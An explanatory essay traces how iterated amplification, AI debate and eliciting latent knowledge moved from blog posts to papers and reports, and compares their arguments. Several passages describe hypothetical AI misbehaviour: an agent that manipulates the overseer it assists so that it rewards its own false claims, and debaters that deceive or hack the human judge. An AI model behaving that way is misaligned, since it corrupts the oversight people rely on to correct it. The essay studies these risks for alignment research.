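# From blog posts to papers and technical reports: amplification, debate and eliciting latent knowledge

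## The three proposals and where each was published

Iterated amplification, debate and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) are three lines of AI safety work on how to train an AI system for a task when its trainers cannot tell whether it has done the task well. Amplification and debate are training methods. ELK is a problem, and the main text on it consists largely of attempted solutions and explanations of why each fails. Paul Christiano wrote or co-wrote the central texts on all three. He completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, joined OpenAI, where he eventually led the language model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) (Filan, 2021).

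Much of this thinking first appeared in informal posts, and papers and a technical report followed or came out alongside them. Each proposal has a blog version, on ai-alignment.com, LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and a formal version, published as an arXiv paper or a technical report. The formal versions were not necessarily peer reviewed.

### Tasks that nobody can grade

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, meaning the labels, rewards or judgments that mark its output as better or worse. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where this signal can come from. In the board game Go, a program can count the score. No such program exists for labelling photographs, but a person can label them. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are "beyond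 human scale". No single person can do them well enough to demonstrate them, or understand enough of the situation to judge another's attempt. A system could in principle be trained on real outcomes, such as economic growth, but it would learn little from one result every several years.

When the right training signal is missing, people fall back on a substitute they can measure. A company might want its system to be good for users in the long run but train it on user ratings, because those are available. If the system is trained hard enough on ratings, it may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into scoring it highly. The missing signal therefore keeps AI from doing useful work, and the substitute can produce behaviour that nobody wanted.

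Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, arrive at the same point by considering progressively harder tasks. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. If the robot is too oddly shaped for a person to show it how to do a backflip, the person can still recognize a good one. On harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so a second system that points out flaws would help. But the alleged flaw might not be real, and then someone has to point that out, and so on.

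### What the proposals are

Amplification gives a person assistants, which are copies of the current model. To judge which of two designs for a city's transit system is better, the person might ask one copy to compare costs, another to compare how useful the designs would be to riders, and a third to look for risks, and then decide how to weigh their answers. The model trains on the answers that the person reaches with this help, and the improved model supplies the assistants for the next round. At the start, the copies answer at random and the person does all the work. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, a 2020 survey, defines amplification as a human answering a question with access to a model, and the training scheme as repeatedly teaching the model to imitate the human with that access.

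The teaching half is called distillation in the posts. A panel of doctors may argue for an hour over each scan, but a trainee who has seen enough scans with the panel's verdicts can eventually give the same verdict at a glance. Similarly, the slow process of a person working with assistants produces question-and-answer pairs, and a fast model learns from them to go straight from question to answer. Without distillation, each round would take far more work than the last.

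HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an imagined limit of amplification. For example, someone with an hour to decide whether to buy a house could pass the question about the roof to a person just like themselves and the question about the mortgage to another. Each of those people also has an hour and can pass on questions in the same way, which is why the abbreviation contains itself. Nobody could staff such a tree of people, but it describes what amplification might approach if every round went well. Christiano and colleagues describe much the same thing, a trained agent that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

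Debate keeps the person as judge and sets two models against each other. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. The models are trained to win, and only one can. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to fight over, not a full list of the pros and cons of Alaska and Bali. For this to produce truth, lying has to be harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues make this their central claim and leave it to experiments to settle whether it holds in each setting.

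ELK starts with a system that may already contain the information people need. Suppose a homeowner checks the porch through a doorbell camera, but a thief has taped a photograph of a quiet porch over the lens. An AI system runs the house's security and can predict exactly what the camera will show, including the photograph, so it presumably represents the tape internally. The homeowner sees a quiet porch and would give the system a perfect rating. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), whose own example is a diamond in a vault, ask how to train a system to report facts like the presence of the tape. Simply training it to answer questions runs into the original problem, because a person has to mark the answers and would mark them wrongly in the cases that matter most.

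### What each kind of publication requires

A blog post requires a decision to post it. Christiano's writing on ai-alignment.com appeared on those terms, which suited ideas he was still changing.

The Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers run by the team behind the discussion site LessWrong, has somewhat stricter requirements for posting. MIRI (2018), a research institute whose staff wrote for the launch, announced on 29 October 2018 that the forum had left beta. According to the forum's FAQ, about 50 to 100 members can post there without review, while everyone else goes through vetting that may take a few days. Readers also judge posts after publication, through votes and comments. The forum's team calls this "peer review", with the quotation marks, and argues that a well-designed forum now serves a young field better than journals or conferences would. A sequence on the forum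 is an ordered list of posts with an introduction. Its curator can include old posts and other people's posts, and need not write anything new.

arXiv is a public server where researchers put papers before peer review, or instead of it. Its moderators check that a submission looks like research and sits in the right subject category, and they do not referee it. The author does have to produce a paper, though, with an abstract and references, and readers in machine learning will usually expect an experiment.

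Peer review adds people who can recommend rejecting a paper. NeurIPS (2019), one of the main machine-learning conferences, has published a decision that illustrates the process. The reviewers were divided, with doubts about the work's originality, since every component had appeared before, and complaints about missing mathematical derivations. After the authors replied and the reviewers discussed it further, the conference accepted the paper as a well-engineered solution. A reviewer could easily have raised the originality complaint against the amplification paper, in which Christiano and colleagues call their method very similar to Expert Iteration, an existing technique for games.

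"Technical report" has no fixed meaning beyond an organisation putting its name on a document. ARC released the ELK report as a Google document and announced it as its first technical report. No editor could have stopped it from appearing, but ARC thanked four people for discussion and comments, and invited questions on the two forums throughout December. This is real scrutiny, and for a long argument with no experiments it is perhaps better than review by three referees with a deadline.

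### Neither 2018 paper has a reviewed version on record

In *Publications*, the list on his website, Christiano names a venue for papers that had one, including NIPS 2017 for a paper on learning from human preferences, FOCS 2018 for one on quantum devices, and NeurIPS 2020 for one on summarising text. He gives only the year for the debate paper, the amplification paper and the ELK report. His page in dblp, a large computer-science bibliography, is consistent with this. The page, *Paul F. Christiano*, lists the human-preferences paper twice, as a preprint and as a conference paper, but lists the debate and amplification papers, both from 2018, only as preprints. The ELK report is not in dblp.

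That page dates from July 2024, so a later publication could be missing from it. This is very unlikely for debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) still cites the 2018 paper as an arXiv preprint, and Irving, who was that paper's first author, would presumably know of a reviewed version. There is no equally recent check for amplification.

The debate paper by Irving and colleagues cites a work by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, titled only "Amplification", with the note "In review, 2018". This is one sign that the amplification paper did go to referees. Neither publication list shows the outcome. The paper may have been rejected, or the three may have decided to leave it as a preprint.

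A proposal published as a paper isn't necessarily very formal either. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) credits the 2018 paper with introducing AI debate but says it didn't formalise or analyse the game. This seems a little harsh, since Irving and colleagues number the rules and prove a theorem about which questions the game can settle. Still, a large part of their paper consists of thought experiments, reasons for optimism and reasons to worry, much of which would read naturally as a blog post.

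### The order of appearance

| Date | Text | Form |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | ALBA, an early scheme of Christiano's for amplification | Blog post |
| 19 March 2017 | "Benign model-free RL" | Blog post |
| 2 May 2018 | *AI safety via debate* | arXiv preprint |
| 19 October 2018 | *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* | arXiv preprint |
| 22 October 2018 | OpenAI's announcement of the amplification paper | Company blog post |
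| From 29 October 2018 | *Iterated Amplification* | Forum sequence |
| Early January 2019 | The amplification paper's entry in that sequence | Link-post |
| 14 December 2021 | *Eliciting latent knowledge* | Technical report |

Amplification at first seems to have followed the ordinary route from post to paper. "Benign model-free RL" recasts ALBA as one instance of a general strategy and argues that the agents it produces would stay benign, meaning they would not work against their users. At the end of the post, Christiano wrote that he had begun to prioritize a practical implementation over further conceptual work because he wanted to learn what works in practice. Nineteen months later, the paper reported an implementation on five toy problems, with a hand-written program standing in for the human. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), posted three days after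 the paper, describes the idea as in its very early stages.

The forum sequence, *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), began ten days after the paper was posted. It collects 23 items, many of them older posts, and includes the paper as the fourth of five entries in its third part, "The scheme". The introduction by Christiano, who was also the paper's lead author, names the 2017 blog post "Benign model-free RL" as the description of iterated amplification in general outline. He adds that the first four entries in "The scheme", which include the paper, all describe variants of one idea, and recommends that readers pick whichever they find clearest and skim the rest.

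Christiano's *Preface to the sequence on iterated amplification* (2018) offers the sequence to readers who want something more structured than ai-alignment.com, and describes amplification as a research program that nobody has yet developed into a solution. The second part of the sequence covers the intuitions behind the scheme, including HCH and corrigibility. Christiano says there that these may matter more than the scheme itself, though they are considerably less formal. The references in Christiano and colleagues' paper include none of his posts, so someone who read the paper first would have had trouble finding this material.

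The January 2019 link-post for *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* gave only the abstract and notices of the next posts. It has no comments, while "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'", a post in the first part of the same sequence, has 73. The gap is probably due more to the format than to the paper's quality, since an abstract gives people less to argue with than an essay does, but it does show that the discussion was happening in the essay's comments.

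The debate paper appeared more than five months before the amplification paper, but the idea of amplification came first. Irving and colleagues write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better.

By the time of ELK, the two kinds of writing had more or less merged. ARC announced ELK in a forum post that linked to the Google document. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a topic page on the forums, dates the announcement to 14 December 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call their text "this post" in its opening sentence and "this report" a few paragraphs later.

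## Iterated amplification: the blog posts compared with the 2018 paper

In their October 2018 paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues describe much the same procedure as Christiano did in his March 2017 blog post "Benign model-free RL", but they leave out the post's argument that the resulting agents would stay benign. They present amplification as a way to train models on tasks that people can't grade.

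### The argument of 2017

Christiano was writing code for ALBA, his 2016 scheme, long before there was a paper. In the code repository, *alba*, he explains that the system was still theoretical. He ran it with mocked-up AI capabilities to specify exactly how it would work, and he admitted to a number of "deal-breaking problems". The 2017 post sets out the general strategy behind ALBA, which is meant for model-free reinforcement learning (the "RL" of the title). This kind of learning trains an agent on rewards without giving it an explicit model of the world to plan with.

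The strategy alternates between two operations. One of them, training, starts with an overseer, H, who is benign but slow. At first H is a person. Reward learning turns H's judgments into a reward function, and a much faster agent, A, learns from it. A must also be robust, meaning that it stays benign on inputs unlike anything in its training, even if it handles them incompetently. For example, a customer-service agent that has never seen a message in Welsh can reply with nonsense, but it shouldn't copy the customer's card number. A ends up weaker than H because it learns only the skills that H can judge and the learning algorithm can learn.

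Amplification then has to make up for the lost capability. H gets an hour to think about each decision and can consult A thousands of times in that time. Christiano writes this combination as Hᴬ. Running it takes thousands of times as much computation as running A, which is fine as long as it makes better decisions. Hᴬ then oversees a new fast agent, which assists H in the next round, and so on.

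Christiano claimed that all of these agents would be benign, by induction. The person at the start is benign. If reward learning and robustness work, a benign overseer produces a benign agent. If amplification works, a person with benign assistants makes a benign overseer, who can train the next agent. The induction is easy only because "works" already includes staying benign, so all the difficulty is in finding operations that work in this sense. Christiano named keeping Hᴬ benign as the key challenge of amplification.

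Christiano also claimed that the last agent would be as capable as any that reinforcement learning could produce. He assumed that for every capability level below that maximum, amplification can raise some weaker agent above it, and that making the assistants stronger never makes the team weaker. If the agents' progress began to level off below the maximum, they would still get close enough to that level for the next round of amplification to take them past it, and training would preserve the gain.

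Christiano wrote that neither claim had a formal version yet, and that a complete one might not be possible. He still thought the basic strategy might have as much as a 50% chance of eventually working for state-of-the-art model-free agents. He considered robustness the largest technical uncertainty. The strategy also didn't cover systems that plan extensively with a model of the world, which he expected to be an obstacle.

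Jessica Taylor (2017), in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda*, objected that ALBA rests on plausibility arguments, which are hard to act on. She granted that amplification plausibly works, but said nobody had a model of people with limited thinking time under which it would work, let alone a proof that real people fit the model. Christiano replied that he didn't expect a formal argument for amplification either. He hoped for plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence behind them. In the same discussion he said that an AI's competence, which the 2018 paper went on to test, can be an empirical claim. That made showing competence much more straightforward than showing that a process of reasoning avoids "bad" optimization, roughly a search for ends that its users wouldn't want.

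### Errors that compound

The induction can fail if the agents are benign only most of the time, as Christiano acknowledged in the 2017 post. Suppose each assistant has an independent 1% chance of being bad, and one bad assistant is enough to make a team fail. A team of ten then fails about 10% of the time. If the next agent inherits that failure rate, a team of ten copies fails about 63% of the time, and one round later failure is nearly certain.

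Christiano had proposed a remedy, called reliability amplification, in October 2016. Three agents discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and all three vote for the proposals they approve of. If one agent is bad, the other two can outvote it, provided they recognize each other's proposals as sound. If each agent is bad 1% of the time, two or more are bad about 0.03% of the time.

This is harder than having three computers do the same sum and taking the majority answer. A question may have many good answers, so two sound agents may not agree on one. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others can probably sway the vote. The discussion also uses thinking time, so the team gains reliability but loses some capability. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the gain would outweigh the loss. If it didn't, he wrote, cascading failures could well make the idea of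 building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones unworkable.

Voting doesn't help when an input makes every copy fail. Security amplification is meant to make such inputs harder to find. Christiano's example is an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". He suggested splitting the input so that no copy reads all of it. One copy reads a single word and others work out how the words fit together, so an attacker has to engineer a situation in which some copy produces the phrase itself. He later noted that the basic approach still seemed plausible but that this technique wouldn't be enough on its own.

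By July 2018, the property that the induction was supposed to pass along had also changed. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (Alex Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, considers a person who delegates to a well-meaning assistant, who delegates to another, and so on. The hundredth assistant may have a badly garbled idea of what the person wanted. Christiano therefore aimed for assistants that are corrigible, meaning that they help their overseers understand and correct them. If a corrigible assistant is unsure what the person wants, it asks. He hoped that corrigibility is simple enough to teach, and that an agent with some of it would want more. According to Zhu, Christiano accepted that he might be wrong about this, and would then be far more pessimistic about his entire agenda.

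### The cost target

In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) asks for an aligned counterpart to whatever AI system works, and it must be nearly as efficient. Without one, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

In the 2017 post he estimated the extra cost of his scheme as

(extra training for reward learning and robustness) + (calls to the overseer per call to the agent) × (cost of the overseer relative to the agent)

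and said he would be happy with 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%. Reward learning and robustness add a tenth to the cost of training. The overseer steps in once for every ten thousand times the agent runs, and costs a thousand times as much when it does, so oversight adds another tenth. A training run that would have taken 100 days takes 120.

The formula leaves out the overhead of training a series of agents. With a naive approach, training ten agents takes ten times as long as training one, which would far exceed all the other overhead. But if each agent takes only a fifth as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together add 25% to the final agent's training time. Christiano gave these numbers as illustrations and had no measurements to support them. His longer-term goal was for the overhead to shrink toward zero as the underlying algorithms improved. He called this plausible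 but far from certain for the part that comes from reward learning and robustness.

### The paper's problem and its training loop

Christiano and colleagues begin the 2018 paper with the problem of a missing training signal and the substitutes people use for it. They raise safety as a reason to avoid bad substitutes, such as user ratings, so their safety concern is about choosing the right goal. They don't argue that an agent trained toward the right goal would stay benign. OpenAI emphasized safety more in its announcement, where it introduced amplification as "an AI safety technique".

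The announcement also states the assumptions more plainly than the paper. A person must be able to split a task into clear smaller parts and do very small instances of it unaided. In OpenAI's example, defending a computer network, someone who can't oversee the whole network can still split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact. They can also tell whether a single log line looks suspicious.

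The agent in the paper is X and the human expert is H. A third component, H', is a model that learns to predict what H would do. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. Asked whether a tenant can leave early, H might first ask X which clause of the lease covers this, then ask what notice that clause requires, and then give an answer. The system records each step.
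2. H' learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and what H finally answers.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to go straight from each of those questions to its answer.

The 2017 post has no component like H', which saves the expert's time. H' only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. It also has to keep learning throughout training, because X's answers change as X improves and H reacts to them differently.

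The finished X doesn't follow H's steps. Christiano and colleagues discard the division into subquestions after training and expect X to find shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving a problem piece by piece can be very inefficient. In the 2017 argument it would also be a reason to worry, because the slow team that produced the answers was open to inspection and X may reach the same answers in a quite different way. In that argument, robustness was supposed to address this risk.

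### What the paper kept, dropped and added

Almost none of the vocabulary of the 2017 argument appears in the 2018 paper. The words "benign", "corrigible" and "robustness" and the phrases "reliability amplification" and "security amplification" don't occur in the paper or its appendices. "Robustly beneficial" occurs once, in the introduction. "Reliability" also occurs once, in a list of things that matter to passengers on a transit route.

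| Element | Blog version, 2017 | Paper, 2018 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person works with copies of the current agent | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| A single agent that learns and also assists its own overseer | An option, with warnings | The only version, without warnings | Kept in part |
| How the agent learns | From rewards based on the overseer's judgments | By predicting the team's answers | Changed |
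| Induction that every agent stays benign | Central | Absent | Dropped |
| Staying benign on unfamiliar inputs | Largest technical uncertainty | Absent | Dropped |
| Compounding errors | A threat to the induction | A slight loss of accuracy | Changed |
| Extra cost | Target of about 20% | About 100% in the experiments | Changed |
| Odds of success | Up to 50% | None given | Dropped |
| Human predictor H' | Absent | Present | Added |
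| Experiments | None | Five toy tasks | Added |
| An account of where training signals come from | Absent | Present | Added |

The 2018 paper keeps more of the blog posts' concerns than a search for their terms would suggest. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues discuss compounding errors, noting that the team is slightly less accurate on harder questions because it needs several correct subanswers from X. The hand-written program that stands in for H includes precautions against this. To find the first step of a route, it collects two candidates, checks both, and keeps the better one. When X's answers contradict each other, it can return a question mark. These precautions are a little like reliability amplification, but they are meant for ordinary mistakes and would not protect against a hostile assistant.

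The 2018 paper also uses nearly the same arrangement as security amplification, but for a different reason. H looks at only small parts of a long document, and H' never sees the whole of it, because the document may be too long for a person to read. In 2016, Christiano wanted to limit what the reader saw because a document might contain something that makes the reader fail.

The paper has data on only one earlier guess, which is how much computation oversight adds. Producing an answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to each model, and X trains on that answer about ten times, so the team's work roughly doubles the computation per question. Christiano had hoped that an overseer using a thousand times as much computation as the agent would add 20%. The paper's overseer uses far less than that relative to the agent and still adds about 100%. The comparison is loose, since this was a first prototype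 on small models and nobody was trying to meet the target.

The paper is frank about its other limits. In section 4.3, Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications:

- A program replaces the person, so the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".
- The tasks are ones where a computer could have supplied the right answers anyway.
- X learns by predicting answers, while many important applications would probably need it to maximize a learned reward.
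- The training questions have to cover every subquestion that might come up, and a real designer would have to arrange this.

This list is as candid as anything in the blog posts, but all four items are about whether the method would produce a capable agent, and none is about whether the agent would be benign.

### Manipulation that rewards itself

In 2017 Christiano preferred to analyse a series of separate agents, but he expected a practical system to use a single agent that learns continuously and also assists its own overseer. He warned that this creates a new danger, because the agent could manipulate its reward function, which would then reward manipulation. Suppose the agent, A, writes essays and also helps the overseer, H, grade them. A begins to claim regularly that leading experts agree with its conclusions. H asks A whether this is credible, A says yes, and the essay gets a high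 grade. Training then reinforces both making the claim and vouching for it.

He suggested two defences. H can sometimes judge without A's help, or H can consult an older version of A. Using older versions sometimes stabilizes programs that learn a game by playing against themselves.

X in the paper is a single agent of this kind, but Christiano and colleagues never consider that it might manipulate H through the answers it gives as an assistant. They mention manipulation only once, in the introduction, where they worry that a system trained on satisfaction ratings might manipulate its users.

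An appendix does describe something close to the second defence. H' consults an average of X's recent versions instead of the current one, a technique called Polyak averaging. The average covers about 1,000 batches of training data. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a standard technique in reinforcement learning, where a lagging copy of a network supplies the targets that the network learns from. They use it only because early experiments suggested it made training more stable.

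The averaging would be weak protection against manipulation. A full training run lasts between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, so the average reaches back over at most 1% of the run. It would smooth out a brief lapse, but a bad habit that lasted longer would enter the average and then the answers that X learns from.

That hardly matters in these experiments. X learns to predict the team's answers and isn't rewarded for steering them, so training gives it no incentive to influence H. H is also a fixed program that can't be swayed by flattery, and it gets the simplest facts directly rather than from X. A mistake could in principle persist if a wrong subanswer from X led the team to a wrong answer that X then learned, but training doesn't favour such mistakes over others.

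The danger returns if X is trained to maximize a reward learned from the team, a change that Christiano and colleagues expect to make in many important applications. Christiano had warned about this arrangement. The list of simplifications was the obvious place to repeat his warning, which would have taken only one sentence.

### Lost, or published elsewhere?

Someone who reads only the paper will miss the safety argument. Three months before the paper came out, Zhu described a common misconception about Christiano's agenda, that the whole plan was to run an aligned assistant for longer, train a new assistant to imitate the result, and repeat. This leaves out the parts meant to keep the assistants aligned, such as inspecting their reasoning and making them robust. The paper's training loop is very close to the misconception, and since its references include none of Christiano's posts, nothing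 in it would correct the reader.

Good evidence also supports a division of labour. Christiano's forum sequence puts "Benign model-free RL", with its warning about manipulation, in the same part as the paper. It also has separate posts on corrigibility, worst-case performance, reliability amplification and security amplification. Christiano introduces the part on the scheme's unfilled "black boxes" as covering some of the most important open questions in AI alignment, which suggests he had not decided to drop that material.

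Christiano also kept the inductive argument. In a 2018 comment he explained why the result of iterated amplification might be aligned. Amplification would preserve alignment, benignness, corrigibility or some similar property. Distillation would preserve it too, as long as the overseer was smart enough relative to the agent being trained, and amplification would make the overseer smart enough. This is nearly the 2017 argument, but it now states the overseer's advantage over the agent as a condition. Christiano saw the scheme's main appeal as splitting alignment into two problems that look easier, although he expected at least one of them to contain almost all of the difficulty.

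Division of labour seems the better explanation, though this is an inference from dates and contents. It also fits what a machine-learning paper could report in 2018. Zhu called it an open question how to make agents more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour. The three could measure accuracy, but it is hard to see what experiment could have shown that a small network trained to find shortest paths was benign.

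Still, splitting the material between the paper and the forum sequence worked only for readers who knew about both and could follow the sequence. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, a later explainer, describes the sequence as possibly "quite difficult to understand". A paragraph in the paper identifying the missing argument and where to find it would have prevented most of the confusion.

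### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, criticized the blog version in March 2018, before the paper appeared. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) grants that some people are reasonably aligned but asks why a huge team of them would be. Christiano had once described such a team to him as people who each live for a single day and pass messages along, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules. If the conversation is about what to order in a restaurant, the man can't get the dish he would like, because he doesn't know what he is saying. Similarly, good people who don't understand what their team is working out couldn't steer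 it.

Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that requires calculus to understand. The agents in the team start out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of their one day. He couldn't see how they would invent the method except by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program. In that case the reasoning would happen in the program, and the agents' goodness wouldn't carry over to it.

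Christiano replied that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so he wanted to start with weak agents without harmful pressures, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification fails if they do. He thought the real disagreement was about whether people can break thinking down into small pieces, and he wanted experiments to settle it. When a commenter objected that there is always pressure toward misalignment, Christiano answered that removing it was a goal he had not achieved. He named pressures he was still struggling with, including ideas that spread through the team because they are good at spreading.

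Yudkowsky thought that a perfect imitation of a good person would be good, and he found this the most interesting part of the proposal. His separate objection was that imitating someone perfectly is harder than surpassing their skill. It would be easier to build a program that beats a given Go master than one whose play scholars couldn't tell from his. An imperfect imitation can also do unwanted things that no test of its output would catch, like a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send out phone signals. Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He was counting on an overseer smarter than the agent, with some insight into its reasoning, and on techniques for finding the situations in which an agent would behave worst. He wrote that both were hard problems, and that if either this kind of oversight or reliability turned out to be impossible,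 he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

The paper answers neither objection. Christiano and colleagues observe that a team of copies is easier to manage than a team of people, because every copy has been trained only to solve the problem it receives, so there are no "incentives, politics, or conflicting preferences". This assumes what the 2017 induction was supposed to establish. The experiments don't answer the objection about imitation either, because they measure how often X gives the right answer, and the program that sends phone signals would score perfectly on that measure.

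The paper does partly answer a smaller objection of Yudkowsky's. In his example, a network plays better Go the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A second network, trained to reach that point immediately and then run for longer, would get stuck there too, because neither network has an outside score to show whether it is improving. Amplification has no outside score either, but in the paper X keeps improving and learns almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. However, the program that splits up the questions is correct, so an agent that imitates it well enough is bound to end up with correct answers. Christiano had answered in March that people, even people with little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers, and an experiment with no people in it can't test that.

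In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano predicted that within about one or two years there would be good demonstrations that people could learn to split up problems as hard as inventing Hessian-free optimization. They would do this without acting as mere parts in a machine they didn't understand. When a reader asked two years later whether the demonstrations had arrived, Christiano replied that he was happy overall with the progress, which was on easier questions, but that it had been much slower than he had hoped.

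## Debate: what the 2018 paper took from earlier posts and which doubts it kept

The amplification paper left out the safety argument of the blog posts, whereas the May 2018 debate paper has a whole section on ways the method could fail. Christiano had set out most of the ingredients of debate in earlier posts, with fairly few doubts.

### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest version of debate as follows:

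1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

The judge also needs instructions, for example to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. In its announcement, OpenAI compared the agents to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury. After training, users can stop at the end of step 2 and take the answer, because an agent that expects a challenge should open with an answer that can survive one.

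In the vacation example, the judge would lean toward Bali after the opening answers, toward Alaska after Alice's point about the passport, and back toward Bali after Bob's point about expedited service. This is why the debate doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure. Alice also can't win by switching to Hawaii, even if Hawaii beats both, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. In training, this loss teaches her to open with Hawaii next time.

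Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. An agent needs to refute only one of its opponent's points. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find this unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. An agent can also argue that nobody can settle the question, but it must defend that claim against an opponent who says otherwise.

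All of this depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, they hope that two agents playing as well as possible would both tell the truth, that ordinary training could find this way of playing, and that the agents would be about as capable as AI trained without safety measures.

### Earlier posts with the same ingredients

Irving and colleagues give only a sentence to how they got from amplification to debate, but Irving gave a longer account in *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, a 2019 podcast from the Future of Life Institute. He had been discussing amplification with Christiano and was concerned that splitting up questions would be too inefficient to compete with unsafe methods. He had also considered training one module to explain an AI's answers, another to explain the explanations, and so on, which seemed ridiculous to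 him because it had no clear end. After DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo came out, Irving realized that if one module looks for flaws in an answer and the next looks for flaws in that criticism, the series becomes a two-player game, which is a kind of problem machine learning was evidently good at.

Christiano had reached a similar idea by another route. He posted *Of arguments and wagers* on ai-alignment.com in January 2020 but says he wrote it in 2014, and a copy on Arbital, an older website, fits the earlier date. In the post, Alice and Bob disagree about the minimum wage, and Judy has too little time and background knowledge to work out who is right. She asks them to bet on which of them would convince her. Suppose each would risk $20 to win $10. Judy can take both bets, collect $20 from the loser and pay $10 to the winner, which leaves her $10 for her time. If one of them won't bet, she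 can consider the matter settled without hearing the arguments.

Alice and Bob can bet on any smaller claim in the same way. In Christiano's example, they disagree about the number of trees in North America. They split the total by country, then split the United States at the Mississippi, and continue until they disagree about the number of trees on one hill, which is easy to check. Irving and colleagues use nearly the same procedure for counting prime numbers. Alice gives a total, Bob says which half of the range she has wrong, and they keep halving until a single number is left for the judge to test.

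Christiano wrote that the motivation for his betting scheme was delegating decisions to very intelligent machines. Two other posts supply more of the 2018 proposal:

- In Arbital's copy of *Human arguments and AI control*, Christiano imagines a consumer who needs advice from finance professionals who don't care about her. She could get a recommendation from one, ask another to argue against it, and reward whichever was more persuasive. He calls this a "classical example", so he wasn't claiming to have invented it. He also suggests testing such schemes on human experts and a judge who doesn't know their field, which Irving and colleagues propose too.
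- In Arbital's copy of *Optimizing with comparisons*, he treats a person's preference between two actions as the score in a zero-sum game, and points out that one learning system can play both sides.

The adversarial questioning, the weaker judge, the narrowing down to a checkable fact and the single system playing against itself all seem to predate the 2018 paper. Irving and colleagues dropped the betting, reduced the rest to a few rules, and added a theorem about which questions the game can settle and a small experiment with images of digits. In their game, an agent should argue for the truth because that is how to beat a liar, whereas Christiano had been counting on some experts wanting to argue for the truth because it is the truth. He said so in reply to a reader of the wagers post who objected that Alice and Bob might both want to mislead Judy.

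The wagers post is older than ALBA, the amplification scheme from February 2016. In the forum thread on Irving and colleagues' paper, Christiano also recalled that his main argument in 2015 for debate was that an error may be so deep in a tree of subquestions that amplification never trains on it, whereas a debater who wants to win has a reason to steer toward it. The sentence about finding debate through amplification therefore fits Irving better than Christiano.

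The paper's references include none of Christiano's posts, so a reader couldn't have learned this history from them. Irving and colleagues do cite informal sources by other people: a blog post about science tests, a Radiolab episode about competitive debating and Yudkowsky's web page on whether an AI could talk its way out of a box.

### Ten reasons to worry

The paper's section "Reasons to worry" has ten entries, which fall into six groups.

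| Group | What could go wrong | Reply in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or biased judges | Judges stick to what they already believe, or can't follow the argument | Choose, instruct and train judges better, and run experiments |
| Whether honesty wins | The judge can't weigh the evidence properly, or every new statement changes the judge's mind | Study debates between people, and ask judges for their opinion as the debate goes on |
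| Loss of performance | Winning debates takes a larger model than just knowing the answer | Looking for objections is a good way to think, and answers without explanations may be dangerous to use |
| Unstable training | Agents become honest, forget how to catch lies, and then one starts lying again | Self-play has worked in games, and agents can practise against older versions |
| Manipulation | An agent hacks the judge or the software, or learns to deceive | Keep statements short and let the opponent expose the attempt |
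| Random processes | An agent picks a very unlikely outcome and makes each step toward it look plausible | None in general |

The replies vary a lot in strength. Several are only claims that researchers could measure the problem if it occurred, which would be useful but wouldn't make it less likely.

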